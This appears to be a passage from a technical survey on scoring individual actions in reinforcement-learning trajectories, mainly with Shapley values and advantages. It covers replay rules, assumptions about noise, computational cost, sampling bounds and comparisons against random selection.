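| skill branch, return 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/8 | −3/8 |
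| luck branch, return 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| luck branch, return 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |

Li and colleagues report that their method gives the first action more credit when it selects the skill branch than when it selects the luck branch. This is true if we average the luck branch over both results of the coin, which gives a score of 0 for the luck branch and 1/8 for the skill branch. But the ranking reverses if we compare one successful episode from each branch, where selecting the luck branch scores 1/4 and selecting the skill branch still scores 1/8. This happens because replays keep the winning coin result from the recorded episode, so every replay that returns to the luck branch succeeds.

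### Training on the scores

Li and colleagues train an agent by replacing the environment's reward for each action with the action's average Shapley value in that state. They prove that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The argument rests mainly on the efficiency property, which means that the scores in an episode add up to G − G′, where G′ is the return of a replay in which the baseline policy chose every action. If the baseline policy is fixed, the average of G′ does not depend on what the agent learns, so a policy that maximises the total score also maximises the return. G is already discounted, so the scores need no further discounting. The result assumes that the noise at different steps is independent and that the scores are exact. Estimates that rely on a critic include some of its error.

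The argument works only if the baseline stays fixed. If the baseline is the agent's own policy and changes as the policy does, G and G′ have the same average, so the total score averages zero for every policy and there is nothing to maximise. In practice, the current policy can be held fixed as the baseline for each update and improved on.

Li and colleagues also state a stronger result, in which each action's update uses only its own score. Their proof uses the sum of all the scores in the episode, and the stronger result fails in SkillLuck. The winning last action raises the expected return by 1/2, but its own score is 3/8. The other 1/8 is in the first action's score, so an update that uses only an action's own score, or its own and later ones, leaves it out. The update still favours the right action here but is smaller than the ordinary one.

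The scores also don't give an untrained agent a reason to prefer the skill branch. The first action scores 1/8 when the last choice wins and −1/8 when it loses, and these cancel out for a random policy. As with advantages, the agent has to learn the last choice before the scores favor the skill branch.

Any gain in learning speed must therefore come largely from less noisy updates. Li and colleagues expect the largest gains when few actions matter, because routine actions then score zero and add no noise. Chance events that are identical in the record and the replay cancel out. When the reward comes only at the end, a replay links it to the first action immediately, whereas the simplest methods for learning values pass the reward information back one step per episode.

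### Learning with noise and delay

Li and colleagues tested this by building the scores into PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They compared this version with ordinary PPO, with REINFORCE, which reinforces actions in proportion to the return that followed, and with eight other credit-assignment methods. A run counted as a success if the agent chose the best action with probability above 0.9 in every state that mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

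The experiment used a 100-step version of SkillLuck with random noise added to every reward. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0 to 100, with 50 runs at each level and up to 3,000 episodes per run. Without noise, several other methods matched or beat the Shapley version, whose estimates were rather rough because it used only one replay per episode. With a standard deviation of 3, the Shapley version did better than all the others, and both PPO and REINFORCE failed.

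Noise with a standard deviation of 3 per step is a severe test, because over 100 steps the standard deviation of the total grows to almost 30, while the reward at stake is at most 1. The result is good evidence that the method works despite noise, but some of the noise does not cancel. If a replay changes the first action, it moves to the other branch and draws new noise for every remaining step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit shrinks once a replay leaves the original trajectory.

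Each replay also takes as many steps as the episode itself, so one replay per episode doubles the number of steps. The Shapley version made up for this in SkillLuck by needing at most a quarter as many episodes. It also did better in a simpler environment, where only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward. With a noise level of 10, the Shapley version succeeded in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO.

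The second benchmark, Combinatorial Lock, tests learning from delayed rewards. At each step the agent can advance along a chain or take a shortcut that ends the episode with an immediate reward, which is always slightly less than half the reward for completing the chain. Li and colleagues used chains of 5 to 25 steps, with 20 runs per length and up to 10,000 episodes per run. Every run started with one successful trajectory in memory, because an agent acting at random would almost never complete a long chain.

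Here the agent needed prioritised trajectory replay as well as the scores. This replay trains more often on remembered episodes whose actions had large scores, and without it failures soon outnumbered the one successful example. With replay, the Shapley version was the only method that still worked on chains longer than 10 steps, and all the other methods had failed by 15.

Li and colleagues say that PPO with prioritised replay also failed, which would show that both parts are necessary. However, the plotted comparison in the technical-report version of their paper doesn't include that run, so it is hard to judge how much of the gain comes from the scores and how much from remembering the successful episode.

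The method also lost its computational advantage on this task. It needed fewer episodes than the other methods but not fewer simulated steps in total, because its 16 replays per episode meant that each episode took 17 times as many steps. Its success declined on the longest chains too, because a replay that changes several actions rarely reaches the final reward, so most replays return the same uninformative result.

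These experiments measure how well an agent learns. The 13-step run through DoorKey, a grid with a key and a locked door, shows the scores themselves most directly. Li and colleagues used 4,096 sampled coalitions and repeated the calculation 20 times. Picking up the key scored about as much as unlocking the door five steps later, although neither action earned an immediate reward. This was true both when the replacements were random and when they came from the navigator that ignores walls.

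This is what the scores should do, since the agent needs both actions. But the other steps that received credit varied with the replacement policy. Nobody had ranked the 13 actions independently, so the experiment can't show that either set of scores is right. A useful check would be to test, in fresh runs, whether replacing the highest-scoring actions makes the agent fail more often than replacing low-scoring ones.

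### A lamp that does nothing

Under the replay rule, the replay stops following the record whenever the state differs from the recorded one, even if the difference is irrelevant. To test this rule, we can add a lamp to the key-and-door example, a case that Li and colleagues did not consider. At the middle move, the agent switches on the lamp with probability 1/2. The lamp doesn't affect the door or how often the agent opens it, but the state includes whether the lamp is on. In the recorded episode, the agent took the key, switched on the lamp and opened the door.

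Suppose a replay keeps the key and door actions and replaces only the lamp action. Half of the time, the lamp is on again, the agent repeats its recorded action at the door, and it succeeds. The other half of the time the lamp is off, so the state at the door doesn't match. The agent then draws a new action and opens the door with probability 1/2. The expected return is 3/4, although the lamp is useless. Calculating the other coalitions in the same way gives:

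| Actions kept | Expected return |
|---|---|
| none, or only the lamp | 1/4 |
| door | 3/8 |
| key, or key and lamp | 1/2 |
| lamp and door | 1/2 |
| key and door | 3/4 |
| all three | 1 |

The Shapley values are 17/48 for the key, 5/48 for the lamp and 14/48 for the door. The lamp's advantage is 0. Its Shapley value comes entirely from keeping the agent on the recorded trajectory, which lets the replay use the recorded door action. The key and door actions still rank highest, so a list of the top two would be right in this example. But most environments contain many irrelevant details like the lamp, such as a robot's exact joint angles or the contents of a software agent's log files.

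These errors average out over many training episodes. If the agent leaves the door shut after taking the key and switching on the lamp, the lamp scores −5/48, which offsets its score in the other case. When an analyst is explaining only one episode, the error remains.

### Does the noise have to be independent?

Switching on the lamp gets credit because Li and colleagues assume that the noise in the agent's choice in one state is independent of the noise in its choice in any other state at the same step. An agent that opened the door with the lamp on might therefore have left it shut with the lamp off, in which case switching on the lamp caused the success. They make the same assumption about the environment's response to different states and actions.

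They defend the assumption of independent noise by saying that it does not restrict the environment. Independent random numbers can generate any probability distribution, so every Markov decision process has a structural model with independent noise, the same transition probabilities and the same optimal policy. The assumption only selects that model. They still list the assumption as a limitation of the method and propose relaxing it in future work.

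The defence is reasonable for training, where averages matter. It doesn't settle how to explain a single episode, because other models fit the same environment and policy equally well. In the lamp example, the agent opens the door half of the time whether the lamp is on or off. That is consistent with several accounts of what it would have done in this episode if the lamp had been off:

| At the door with the lamp off, the agent would have made | Key | Lamp | Door |
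|---|---|---|---|
| the same choice | 18/48 | 0 | 18/48 |
| an independent choice | 17/48 | 5/48 | 14/48 |
| the opposite choice | 16/48 | 10/48 | 10/48 |

We can't distinguish these rows from recorded episodes, however many we collect, because the agent never reaches the door both with the lamp on and with it off in the same episode. The first row is the natural interpretation if we know the agent ignores the lamp.

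Lee and colleagues prove that this problem arises more generally. When all the variables are binary, observational data alone place no limits on any counterfactual Shapley value. Even experiments may not be enough to determine the value. In one of their examples, a trader profits if a bet on a share's direction matches a random price movement. In another, the trader tosses a coin that has nothing to do with the profit. In both, the trader profits half of the time whatever the bet or the toss, but the bet should score 1/2 and the toss 0. With independent noise, both would score 1/4. They recommend reporting a range when the available knowledge cannot determine a single value. For the lamp, the range would be from 0 to 10/48.

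Li and colleagues' results for luck also depend on this choice. Their rule reuses a recorded reward only if the action is unchanged. Taken literally, the rule tosses the coin on the luck branch again whenever the last action changes. In an episode where the coin toss won, the first and last actions then both score 3/16, although the last action has no effect on the probability of winning. The score of zero they report for the last action is correct if it is averaged over both coin results, or if the coin lands the same way whatever the agent does.

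The problem is larger in the paper's example of how noise cancels. The agent chooses X as 0 or 1, a fair coin U lands on 0 or 1, and the return is 100U + X. If the coin stays the same when X changes, choosing 1 instead of 0 always adds 1 to the return, however noisy the return is. Suppose U and X were both 1, and replacements for X are uniformly random. With the same coin, the action scores 0.5, which is also its advantage. If the replay tosses the coin again whenever X changes, as the published rule requires, the action scores 25.5, 25 of which comes from the lucky first toss.

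In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) instead require the noise to be monotonic. Roughly, this means that outcomes have an order and that a higher noise value never produces a lower outcome, whatever the state. An agent equally likely to open the door in both lighting conditions would then make the same choice in both, and the lamp would score 0. Like Li and colleagues, they can represent every decision process this way, but they state that the assumption restricts the set of possible counterfactuals.

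In a simulated sepsis case in which treatment failed, Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate an 82% chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden an AI assistant's recommendation at step 10. This estimate depends on an assumption about the noise, and a different assumption could give a different figure for the same patient and simulator.

A program usually makes its random choices from a stored sequence of random numbers, so an analyst who controls the simulator can often replay the episode with the lamp off and the same numbers instead of guessing how the noise would have turned out. The replay shows what that program would have done, but rewriting the program to use the numbers differently could change the result, even if all its probabilities stayed the same. A physical robot or a human operator has no stored numbers to reuse, so the analyst can score the episode under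 more than one noise assumption to find the actions that are critical under all of them.

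## What each method costs to compute

Scoring an episode under several noise assumptions means repeating all the replays, and even one set of scores can take a lot of computation. A Shapley value depends on the expected return of every coalition, and each extra action doubles the number of coalitions. Fifty actions form 2^50 coalitions, or about 10^15. At a thousand rollouts (simulated runs of the episode) per second, running each coalition once would take more than 35,000 years. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 players.

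Faigle and Kern proved in *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* that, in general, every exact algorithm for Shapley values needs an exponential number of operations, even for games without constraints. When the coalition values come from a simulator, the analyst has to simulate every coalition to get exact scores, because each coalition's value enters every action's score with a non-zero weight. Faigle and Kern also showed that computing Shapley values is #P-hard even for simple games, in which each coalition either wins or loses, as in a deterministic episode that ends in success or failure. A fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

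### Sampling the orders

These results leave room for approximation. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, average over a random sample of orders. For a trajectory, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the T actions in a random order.
2. Run the episode with every action replaced and note the return.
3. Restore the recorded actions one at a time in that order, run the episode again after each, and credit the action with the change in return.
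4. Repeat this for M orders and average each action's credits.

One order gives a credit to every action, so the analyst does not need to sample orders separately for each action. If the environment or the replacement actions are random, one rollout per coalition is still enough, because the noise averages out over the orders. In a deterministic environment, each order takes T new rollouts, since the return of the complete trajectory is already recorded.

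When returns lie between 0 and 1, each credit lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values with a known range is likely to stray from its mean, then gives

P(|estimate − φₜ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−Mε²/2)

Adding this probability over all T actions, and requiring the total to be at most δ, gives the number of orders that is always sufficient:

M ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2T/δ)

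*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) derives this as a step in a proof about scoring training data. For 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.05 on all 50 actions, it gives 800 × ln 2000, or about 6,100 orders and roughly 300,000 rollouts. The paper's theorem instead limits the combined error (the square root of the sum of the squared errors), which takes T times as many orders, or about 15 million rollouts here.

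The bound covers the worst case, but an action whose contribution hardly varies needs far fewer orders. Maleki and colleagues give a second bound, σ²/(δε²), for a single action whose contributions have variance σ². If the variance is 0.01, 80 orders are enough for that action, compared with about 2,950 under the first bound. They criticise an earlier bound based on the central limit theorem because it is exact only as the sample size approaches infinity, and its error for a finite sample is unknown.

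The analyst rarely knows the variance in advance, and estimating it from the first few orders is risky. Suppose all 50 actions in a run are necessary for success, and a null action replaces any that are missing. An action then gets credit only when it is added last, which happens in one order out of 50. After 100 orders, about seven of the 50 actions will never have been added last. Their estimated scores and variances will both be 0, although removing any one of them would have made the episode fail. The true scores are all 0.02, so the guarantee of 0.05 is too coarse to distinguish these actions from routine ones. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.01 would take 25 times as many rollouts.

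Maleki and colleagues suggest sampling each coalition size separately, which solves this problem. An action's contribution is 1 when all 49 other actions are present and 0 at every smaller size, so one sample per size gives exactly 1/50. Sampling by size helps less when coalitions of the same size have very different effects.

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested order sampling against exact Shapley values in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulated an economy and a financial market in which four language-model agents each acted five times, and scored the 20 actions for their contribution to a surge in instability. They replaced actions with safe ones chosen by experts, so the replays needed no new output from the language models. With 10 orders, the average cosine similarity to the exact scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the simulation and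 the model. With 1,000 orders, or about 20,000 simulations, it exceeded 0.99 in every case. These results are encouraging for finding the largest scores. However, cosine similarity depends mostly on those scores, so actions in the middle of the ranking could still be in the wrong order.

### Advantages from rollouts or a critic

Estimating advantages by rollouts takes about as many rollouts as estimating Shapley values with the same guarantee. In a deterministic environment, where advantages are differences between neighbouring prefix values, the analyst can run the episode once from each prefix, take the differences and repeat. This is order sampling that always uses chronological order. The differences again lie between −1 and 1, so the same inequality gives about 6,100 repetitions and 300,000 rollouts. Shapley values involve vastly more coalitions, but that doesn't itself increase the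 sampling error, which depends on how widely the contributions vary.

The rollouts for advantages are shorter because they can start from a recorded state, which leaves half of the episode to simulate on average. A Shapley coalition usually replaces one of the first few actions, so its rollout covers nearly the whole episode. In a random environment, however, advantages need about twice as many rollouts, because the recorded next state depends partly on chance and the analyst has to estimate Q(s,a) with separate rollouts that repeat the recorded action.

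A learned critic greatly reduces the computation. Scoring all 50 actions takes about 50 evaluations of the network, which can run in one batch. If the training method already used a critic, no further training is needed. Otherwise, training one takes many episodes, which is worthwhile only if there are many trajectories to score.

Using more computation during scoring does not remove a critic's bias, because the same network gives the same answer each time. To guarantee that the difference between two value estimates is off by no more than 0.05, the critic has to be accurate to within 0.025 in every state. The critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested are probably not this accurate.

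A critic can still reduce the number of rollouts by shortlisting the actions to check. Checking three actions instead of 50, with the same accuracy and overall confidence, takes about 23,000 rollouts. A shortlist works for Shapley values as well as advantages, because one can sample coalitions for a single action and run each with and without it. However, if the critic undervalues an important action, that action may be left off the shortlist and never checked.

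Random choice needs no rollouts, critic or rewards. It only needs to know how many steps the trajectory has.

### Using one replay for every score

Order sampling uses each rollout for at most two actions, the one that has just entered and the one that enters next. Li and colleagues use each replay to update all T scores. Let Z be the set of replaced actions and f(Z) the resulting loss of return. The Shapley value is then a weighted sum over all coalitions:

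φₜ = Σ_Z κₜ(Z) f(Z)

If t is in Z, the weight κₜ(Z) is 1/[T × C(T − 1, |Z| − 1)]. Otherwise, it is −1/[T × C(T − 1, |Z|)]. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Roughly, an action's score rises when replacing it along with others causes a large loss, and falls when replacing only other actions causes a large loss.

The Shapley estimator draws M coalitions at random, replays each one and divides its weight by the probability of drawing it. Each replay has T steps, so the total is O(TM) steps. Sampling M coalitions separately for each of the T actions would take O(T²M) steps.

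The number of replays saved by using each one to update every action's score depends on how much noise each replay adds. In the key-and-door example, replacing only the key action lowers the return by 1/2. This result raises the key's score and lowers the scores of the corridor move and the door. Other coalitions eventually cancel the effect on the corridor move, but after only a few replays a routine action can still have a sizeable score. Order sampling with shared random numbers always gives a score of exactly 0 to an action that changes nothing.

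The distribution over coalition sizes matters a great deal. If every coalition were equally likely, nearly all samples would replace about half of the actions, while the coalitions with the largest weights, those that replace one action or all but one, would almost never appear. Li and colleagues note that this makes the variance grow exponentially with T. The distribution that they prove to be best selects size k with probability proportional to

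√(1/k + 1/(T − k))

for k below T, with a small extra probability for replacing everything. With 50 actions, sizes 1 and 49 each get about 5% of the samples and size 25 gets 1.5%. The proof minimises an upper limit on the variance that treats the losses at every size as equally variable. If replacing one action rarely changes the return, a different distribution would do better.

With this distribution, the variance of one sampled term stays below 10 for returns between 0 and 1, for trajectories of any length. Li and colleagues leave precise finite-sample bounds to future work, but Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, gives about 48,000 replays for the same 50-step guarantee, roughly a sixth of the number for order sampling. The difference between the two methods grows with T in the worst case, though it can disappear in trajectories where most actions are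 routine.

Sampling may not be worthwhile for short trajectories. Li and colleagues drew 4,096 samples for their 13-step DoorKey run, which has only 8,192 possible coalitions. During training, one replay per episode can be enough, because the errors average out.

Jia and colleagues use a related idea to score N pieces of training data. They use each random coalition to help estimate the difference between every pair of scores, then calculate the scores from these differences and the known total. The number of coalitions they need to guarantee a limit on the combined error grows as N(log N)², compared with N² log N for order sampling. They can reduce this number further if only a few players have large scores and adding a player never lowers a coalition's value. The first condition suits trajectories with few critical actions, but the second fails whenever restoring a recorded mistake lowers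 the return.

### Reducing the noise

Li and colleagues also pair each coalition with its complement, so that one replay replaces exactly the actions that the other keeps. The two coalitions have equal and opposite weights in every score, so any loss they have in common cancels. In the key-and-door example, replacing only the key loses 1/2, as does replacing the other two actions. These losses cancel, which removes the corridor's false penalty but also means the pair gives no credit to the key, whose score has to come from other coalitions. Pairing needs at least two replays per episode, so it can't be used when training uses only one.

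Using the same random numbers in the replays being compared can also reduce the number of replays needed. If two returns have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance to a tenth of what independent replays would give. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) applies this to a simulated robot arm by using one random seed for all the coalitions in a sampled order and a new seed for the next order. This leaves the expected scores unchanged, whereas reusing only the random outcomes of the recorded episode, as Li and colleagues do, changes what the scores measure. The reduction in variance may be small if a changed action makes the program use its random numbers for different events.

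A value network can also replace the noisy later part of each replay with a prediction. Li and colleagues control this with a parameter λ like the one in generalized advantage estimation, where λ = 1 means using only simulated rewards. If V is the network's prediction and V_π the true value, they prove that

|bias of φₜ| ≤ [2γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ)] × max|V − V_π|

If the network's largest error is 0.05 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 0.099 at λ = 0 and still 0.083 at λ = 0.95. Without a discount, the bound is twice the largest error for every λ below 1. The largest error may occur in an off-track state that the network rarely saw in training.

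This variant evaluates the network O(TM) times per trajectory, compared with O(T) for ordinary PPO. Li and colleagues argue that the extra evaluations are acceptable when they run in batches and take less time than the simulator. But their listed settings use λ = 1, so the training results do not show how well the predictions work.

### Fewer players, fewer coalitions

Grouping consecutive steps reduces the number of players. Dividing 50 steps into five phases of ten, for example, reduces the number of coalitions from about 10^15 to 32. Kim and Park divide a successful run into phases by looking for abrupt changes in the robot's movements. Because the policy issues several movements per decision, they then shift each boundary to the nearest point where it made a new decision. Their players are combinations of a phase and an input, such as the camera image during the grasp, so the scores show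 which information the robot needed and when, not which movements mattered. They sampled 128 orders per task. For 20 players, the bound above would guarantee only that the error is at most 0.32, although the typical error should be much smaller.

Grouping actions can hide one decisive action among routine ones. It also changes how actions share credit. Suppose success requires taking a key, taking a lamp and opening a door, and null actions replace any that are missing. Each action then has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the key and lamp actions are grouped as one player, that player gets 1/2, although the two actions would get a total of 2/3 separately. Fixed boundaries between groups also cause problems when a replay runs slowly, because a robot arm may still be reaching for the object when the grasping phase begins.

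Truncation leaves out coalitions that are unlikely to matter. Ghosh and Dutta score training data by starting with the largest subsets and working down until the trained agent fails. In their experiments, a single failure ends the search. Applied to actions, this rule could give very inaccurate scores. If a trajectory includes picking up two interchangeable keys and opening a door, removing the door action causes failure but removing either key pickup alone does not, so the result depends on which subset is tested first.

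Ghosh and Dutta report reducing computation by between 50% and 99.9%, but their formula does not seem to match this procedure. For 15 data points and a cut-off of five, the formula gives a reduction of 99.9%, whereas a search from the full set down to subsets of five would cover 94% of all subsets. The worst case is exponential either way.

Caching stores coalition values for later use. *CASI* (2026) scores five actions of a retrieval agent, using all 31 non-empty coalitions. It stores the results that each action retrieved, so it can score each coalition without repeating the searches. This requires that no search affects the results of another, so it doesn't work if the agent wrote its second query after reading the results of the first.

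For larger sets, *CASI* samples orders and evaluates each repeated coalition only once. In a 50-step trajectory, reusing results this way would save only about 10% of the rollouts across 6,100 orders, because most coalitions never recur. It would also make the estimates less reliable in a random environment. The empty coalition occurs in every order, so if its stored return came from a single lucky run, sampling more orders would not average out the error.

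A network can also learn to predict the scores. Beechey and Şimşek train one to score the features of a state, because sampled scores do not carry over to other states and become outdated whenever the policy changes. The trained network gives all the scores in one evaluation. Their method then divides any gap between the sum of the scores and the correct total equally among the features, so the scores satisfy efficiency even when the individual predictions are poor.

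### When some orders are impossible

Asymmetric Shapley values use only the orders that respect known dependencies, which can also make them easier to compute. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) proves this for prediction models in which one input influences all the others, which are otherwise independent. In this setting, asymmetric values take polynomial time for models such as decision trees, while ordinary Shapley values are #P-hard even for a model that uses only one input.

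The proof uses the fact that every permitted order starts with the common cause. The common cause's score is therefore a single difference between two average predictions. Once the value of the common cause is known, the other inputs are independent, and fast methods already exist for computing Shapley values of decision trees with independent inputs. The result does not help with neural networks, because even the independent case is intractable for them.

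The theorem does not apply directly to trajectories, where coalition values come from simulation instead of a known probability distribution. But the analyst can still use a second idea from the paper, which is to evaluate each set of preceding actions only once. Two orders give an action the same contribution if the same set of actions comes before it. In a medical network called Child, Companeetz and colleagues counted 7.4 × 10^11 permitted orders, but on average only about 2,000 different sets could come before an input. They found all of these sets in less than a second.

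Suppose a 50-step trajectory consists of two independent tasks of 25 steps each, and the agent switched between them. Steps within a task have to stay in order. This permits about 1.3 × 10^14 orders but only 26 × 26 = 676 feasible coalitions, because each coalition combines a prefix of one task with a prefix of the other. Computing exact Shapley values is then practical, at least in a deterministic environment. Five tasks of ten steps give 161,051 coalitions. The hard part is knowing which steps depend on which, since a wrongly assumed dependency changes the scores.

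When there are too many sets, one can sample permitted orders. For Child, 1,000 sampled orders gave an average relative error of about 8%, and the relative errors were largest for the smallest scores.

### What a rollout requires

A rollout count doesn't measure how hard each rollout is to carry out. Li and colleagues restrict their method to simulators that can return to an earlier state. Returning to an earlier state is easy in a board game or a written mathematical solution, but for a software agent it means restoring files, databases and running programs. If the system can't save intermediate states, the analyst can repeat the recorded actions from the start, but in a random environment the episode may not reach the same state.

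Some actions, such as sending an email, buying a ticket or deleting a customer's records, are irreversible, so an agent cannot safely repeat them thousands of times to find out how much they mattered. The rollouts need a copy of the system in which these actions have no outside effects. The copy also has to respond realistically, because an agent whose order is never confirmed could fail for reasons unrelated to the action under study.

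If a real robot took one minute per attempt, 300,000 attempts would take 208 days of continuous running. Zhang describes software agents that use about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. For these agents, order sampling with the same guarantee would take about 400,000 rollouts and could use around 50 billion tokens to explain one trajectory. At this scale, an analyst would have to accept larger errors, group the turns or use a critic.

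If there are only logged data, the rollouts must run in a learned model of the environment. Ghosh and Dutta recommend such models where real interaction is expensive or dangerous. Small errors accumulate over a long rollout. A model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 50 steps of a rollout right only 61% of the time.

Shapley values are especially prone to these errors because their coalitions often lead to off-track states, which may not appear in the log. In a deterministic environment, a critic can estimate advantages by evaluating only recorded states. It still has to predict what the chosen policy would do from those states, which is difficult if the data came from other policies. Beechey and Şimşek point out that such data may contain few or no examples of the behaviour under study.

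The table shows how much computation each method needs for one 50-step trajectory with returns between 0 and 1. Each rollout count is an upper limit on the number needed to keep the error within 0.05 on every action with 95% confidence.

| Method | Cost | Data needed | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, exact | about 10^15 coalition values | simulator that can restart the episode and replace any action | errors in the coalition values |
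| Shapley values, sampled orders | 300,000 rollouts | same simulator, or a learned model | sampling noise, and model errors in off-track states |
| Shapley values, sampled coalitions | 48,000 rollouts | same simulator, or a learned model | sampling noise, which also affects routine actions |
| Advantage, rollouts | 300,000 shorter rollouts, or about twice as many in a random environment | simulator that can return to each recorded state | sampling noise |
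| Advantage, critic | about 50 network evaluations, plus training | many trajectories with rewards | bias in the critic |
| Random choice | none | the number of steps | selection takes no account of an action's effect |

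## Random selection as a control, and a direct comparison on offline data

Random selection needs no rollouts, so a score that takes 300,000 is worth computing only if it picks better actions. To select at random, the analyst draws k of the T actions so that every set of k is equally likely. *Worse than Random* (Rajabinasab, Chelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent procedure, which gives every item an independent random number between 0 and 1, treats the numbers as importance scores and keeps the k highest. The random scores then go through the same ranking and test as any other score.

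They compared random selection with eight methods for choosing input features without labels, using 23 data sets with features such as gene measurements and pixels. None of the eight was significantly better than random selection, whether a classifier or a clustering algorithm used the chosen features. In individual comparisons, a method was worse than random selection by more than two standard deviations in 34% of cases and better by more than two in 21%. Earlier researchers had mostly compared new methods with one another, which cannot show whether they all perform at about the level of chance.

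This concerns features rather than actions, so we can conclude little from it about Shapley values or advantages of actions. But the same mistake is easy to make with trajectories, because replacing actions usually does some damage wherever they are. An agent that loses a game after an analyst replaces its ten highest-scoring actions might have lost whichever ten the analyst replaced.

### What chance alone achieves

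If m of the T actions are critical, k random picks find km/T of them on average. The probability that they find none is

P(none) = C(T − m, k) / C(T, k)

Suppose 2 of 100 actions are critical and the selection budget is 10. Random selection misses both if both fall among the 90 actions it leaves out, so

P(at least one) = 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) ≈ 0.19

P(both) = (10 × 9)/(100 × 99) ≈ 0.009

Random selection finds at least one critical action in 19% of draws and both in 0.9%, whereas a perfect score finds both every time. Random selection would need a budget of 71 to have an even chance of finding both. The next table shows how quickly the comparison changes with the number of critical actions and the budget.

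| Critical actions among 100 | Budget k | Random finds at least one | Average number found at random | Number a perfect score finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 19% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 75% | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 67% | 1 | 10 |
| 60 | 10 | over 99.9% | 6 | 10 |

The last row is plausible. *TrajEvolve* (2026) replays a successful household task with one step removed at a time. The agent had searched two drawers without success, then found an object, cleaned it and delivered it. Six of its ten steps were necessary. Two steps picked at random would include at least one necessary step 87% of the time, so a test that only measures whether the task fails would barely distinguish random selection from perfect selection.

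A large budget has the same effect. In the key-and-door example, suppose a null action replaces each chosen action and the agent repeats the others. With a budget of one, random selection causes failure two times out of three. With a budget of two, every pair contains the key or the door action, so choosing actions by even the worst score causes failure every time.

Redundant causes also narrow the gap between random selection and selection by score. Suppose the agent picks up ten interchangeable keys during a 100-step episode. An analyst who only needs to learn that a key mattered can read any one of those ten actions, and ten random picks include at least one of them 67% of the time. Now suppose a test removes three chosen actions. If the score ranks the keys first, the test removes three keys and the outcome doesn't change, because the agent still has seven. Removing three random actions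 usually changes nothing either, but it may remove the action that opens the door.

Another benefit of random picks is that they spread out. On image data, several of the methods that Rajabinasab and colleagues tested did much worse than random, probably because they chose many neighbouring pixels that carried the same information. Neighbouring steps in a trajectory are often just as similar, so the ten steps with the highest advantages may all come from one moment and leave out another that mattered almost as much.

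The results of random selection vary because a draw may or may not include a critical action. If 2 of 100 actions are critical and each draw selects 10, 81% of draws find neither and 18% find exactly one. The mean number found is 0.2, and the standard deviation is 0.42, about twice the mean. Rajabinasab and colleagues therefore repeat random selection 100 times and report the mean and standard deviation. They found the widest variation when few features were selected, and analysts looking for a short list of actions will usually be selecting few as well.

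Averaging over many trajectories also makes the result of random selection more predictable. Over 500 trajectories of this kind, random selection would be expected to find 100 critical actions in total, with a standard deviation of about 9. That is predictable enough to serve as a check on the experiment. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), random selection of steps for training software agents placed 10% of its picks in the top tenth of steps, and a better selector placed 2.8 times that share there.

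### Replacing the chosen actions

Real trajectories rarely come with an independent list of critical actions, so researchers usually test a selection by its consequences. In a removal test, they replace the selected actions, measure how much the return drops, and compare that with the drop from replacing the same number of randomly chosen actions.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, use a version of this test from an earlier method called EDGE. They rank the steps of a recorded episode and find the longest unbroken run of steps within the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. They then repeat the recorded actions up to the start of that run, make the agent act randomly for the length of the run, and let its policy finish the episode. If the return changes by d, the largest possible change is d_max, and the run covers l of the episode's L steps, the fidelity score is

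log(|d|/d_max) − log(l/L)

A higher score means a larger change per replaced step. With natural logarithms, a run that covers 10% of the episode and causes half of the largest possible change scores log 5, or 1.6. A run that covers 30% and causes the largest possible change scores 1.2, and a single step out of 200 that causes 5% of it scores 2.3. A method whose top-ranked steps are scattered will produce short runs, so it can score well even if replacing those runs changes little.

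Letting the policy finish the episode can also make early steps look more critical than they are. Suppose the original key-and-door agent succeeds and the test replaces only its corridor move. The agent then chooses again at the door and opens it half of the time, so the average return falls from 1 to 1/2 even though the corridor move had no effect. The earlier the replaced step, the more lucky choices the agent has to repeat. Comparing against random picks only partly corrects for this, because a score that happens to favour early steps would still beat them. A better control would also rerun the episode from the same point without replacing anything.

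StateMask trains a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether the agent acts normally or takes a random action. Training encourages as many random actions as possible while keeping the expected return close to what the agent gets without the mask. A step's importance is the probability that the mask lets the agent act normally. Like the Q-gap, this score is assigned to a state, so it identifies moments when acting randomly would lower the return.

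In ten games, the mask had higher fidelity scores than the state value V(s), the gap between the best and average Q, and EDGE, which fits a statistical model to recorded episodes. Cheng and colleagues also disturbed the agent at the steps each method ranked highest. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's winning rate fell in three of the games.

| Game and share of steps disturbed | EDGE | State value | Best Q minus average Q | StateMask |
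|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 10% | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| Pong, 30% | 71.1 | 70.1 | 62.6 | 86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, 10% | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, 30% | 11.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| StarCraft II, 10% | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| StarCraft II, 30% | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

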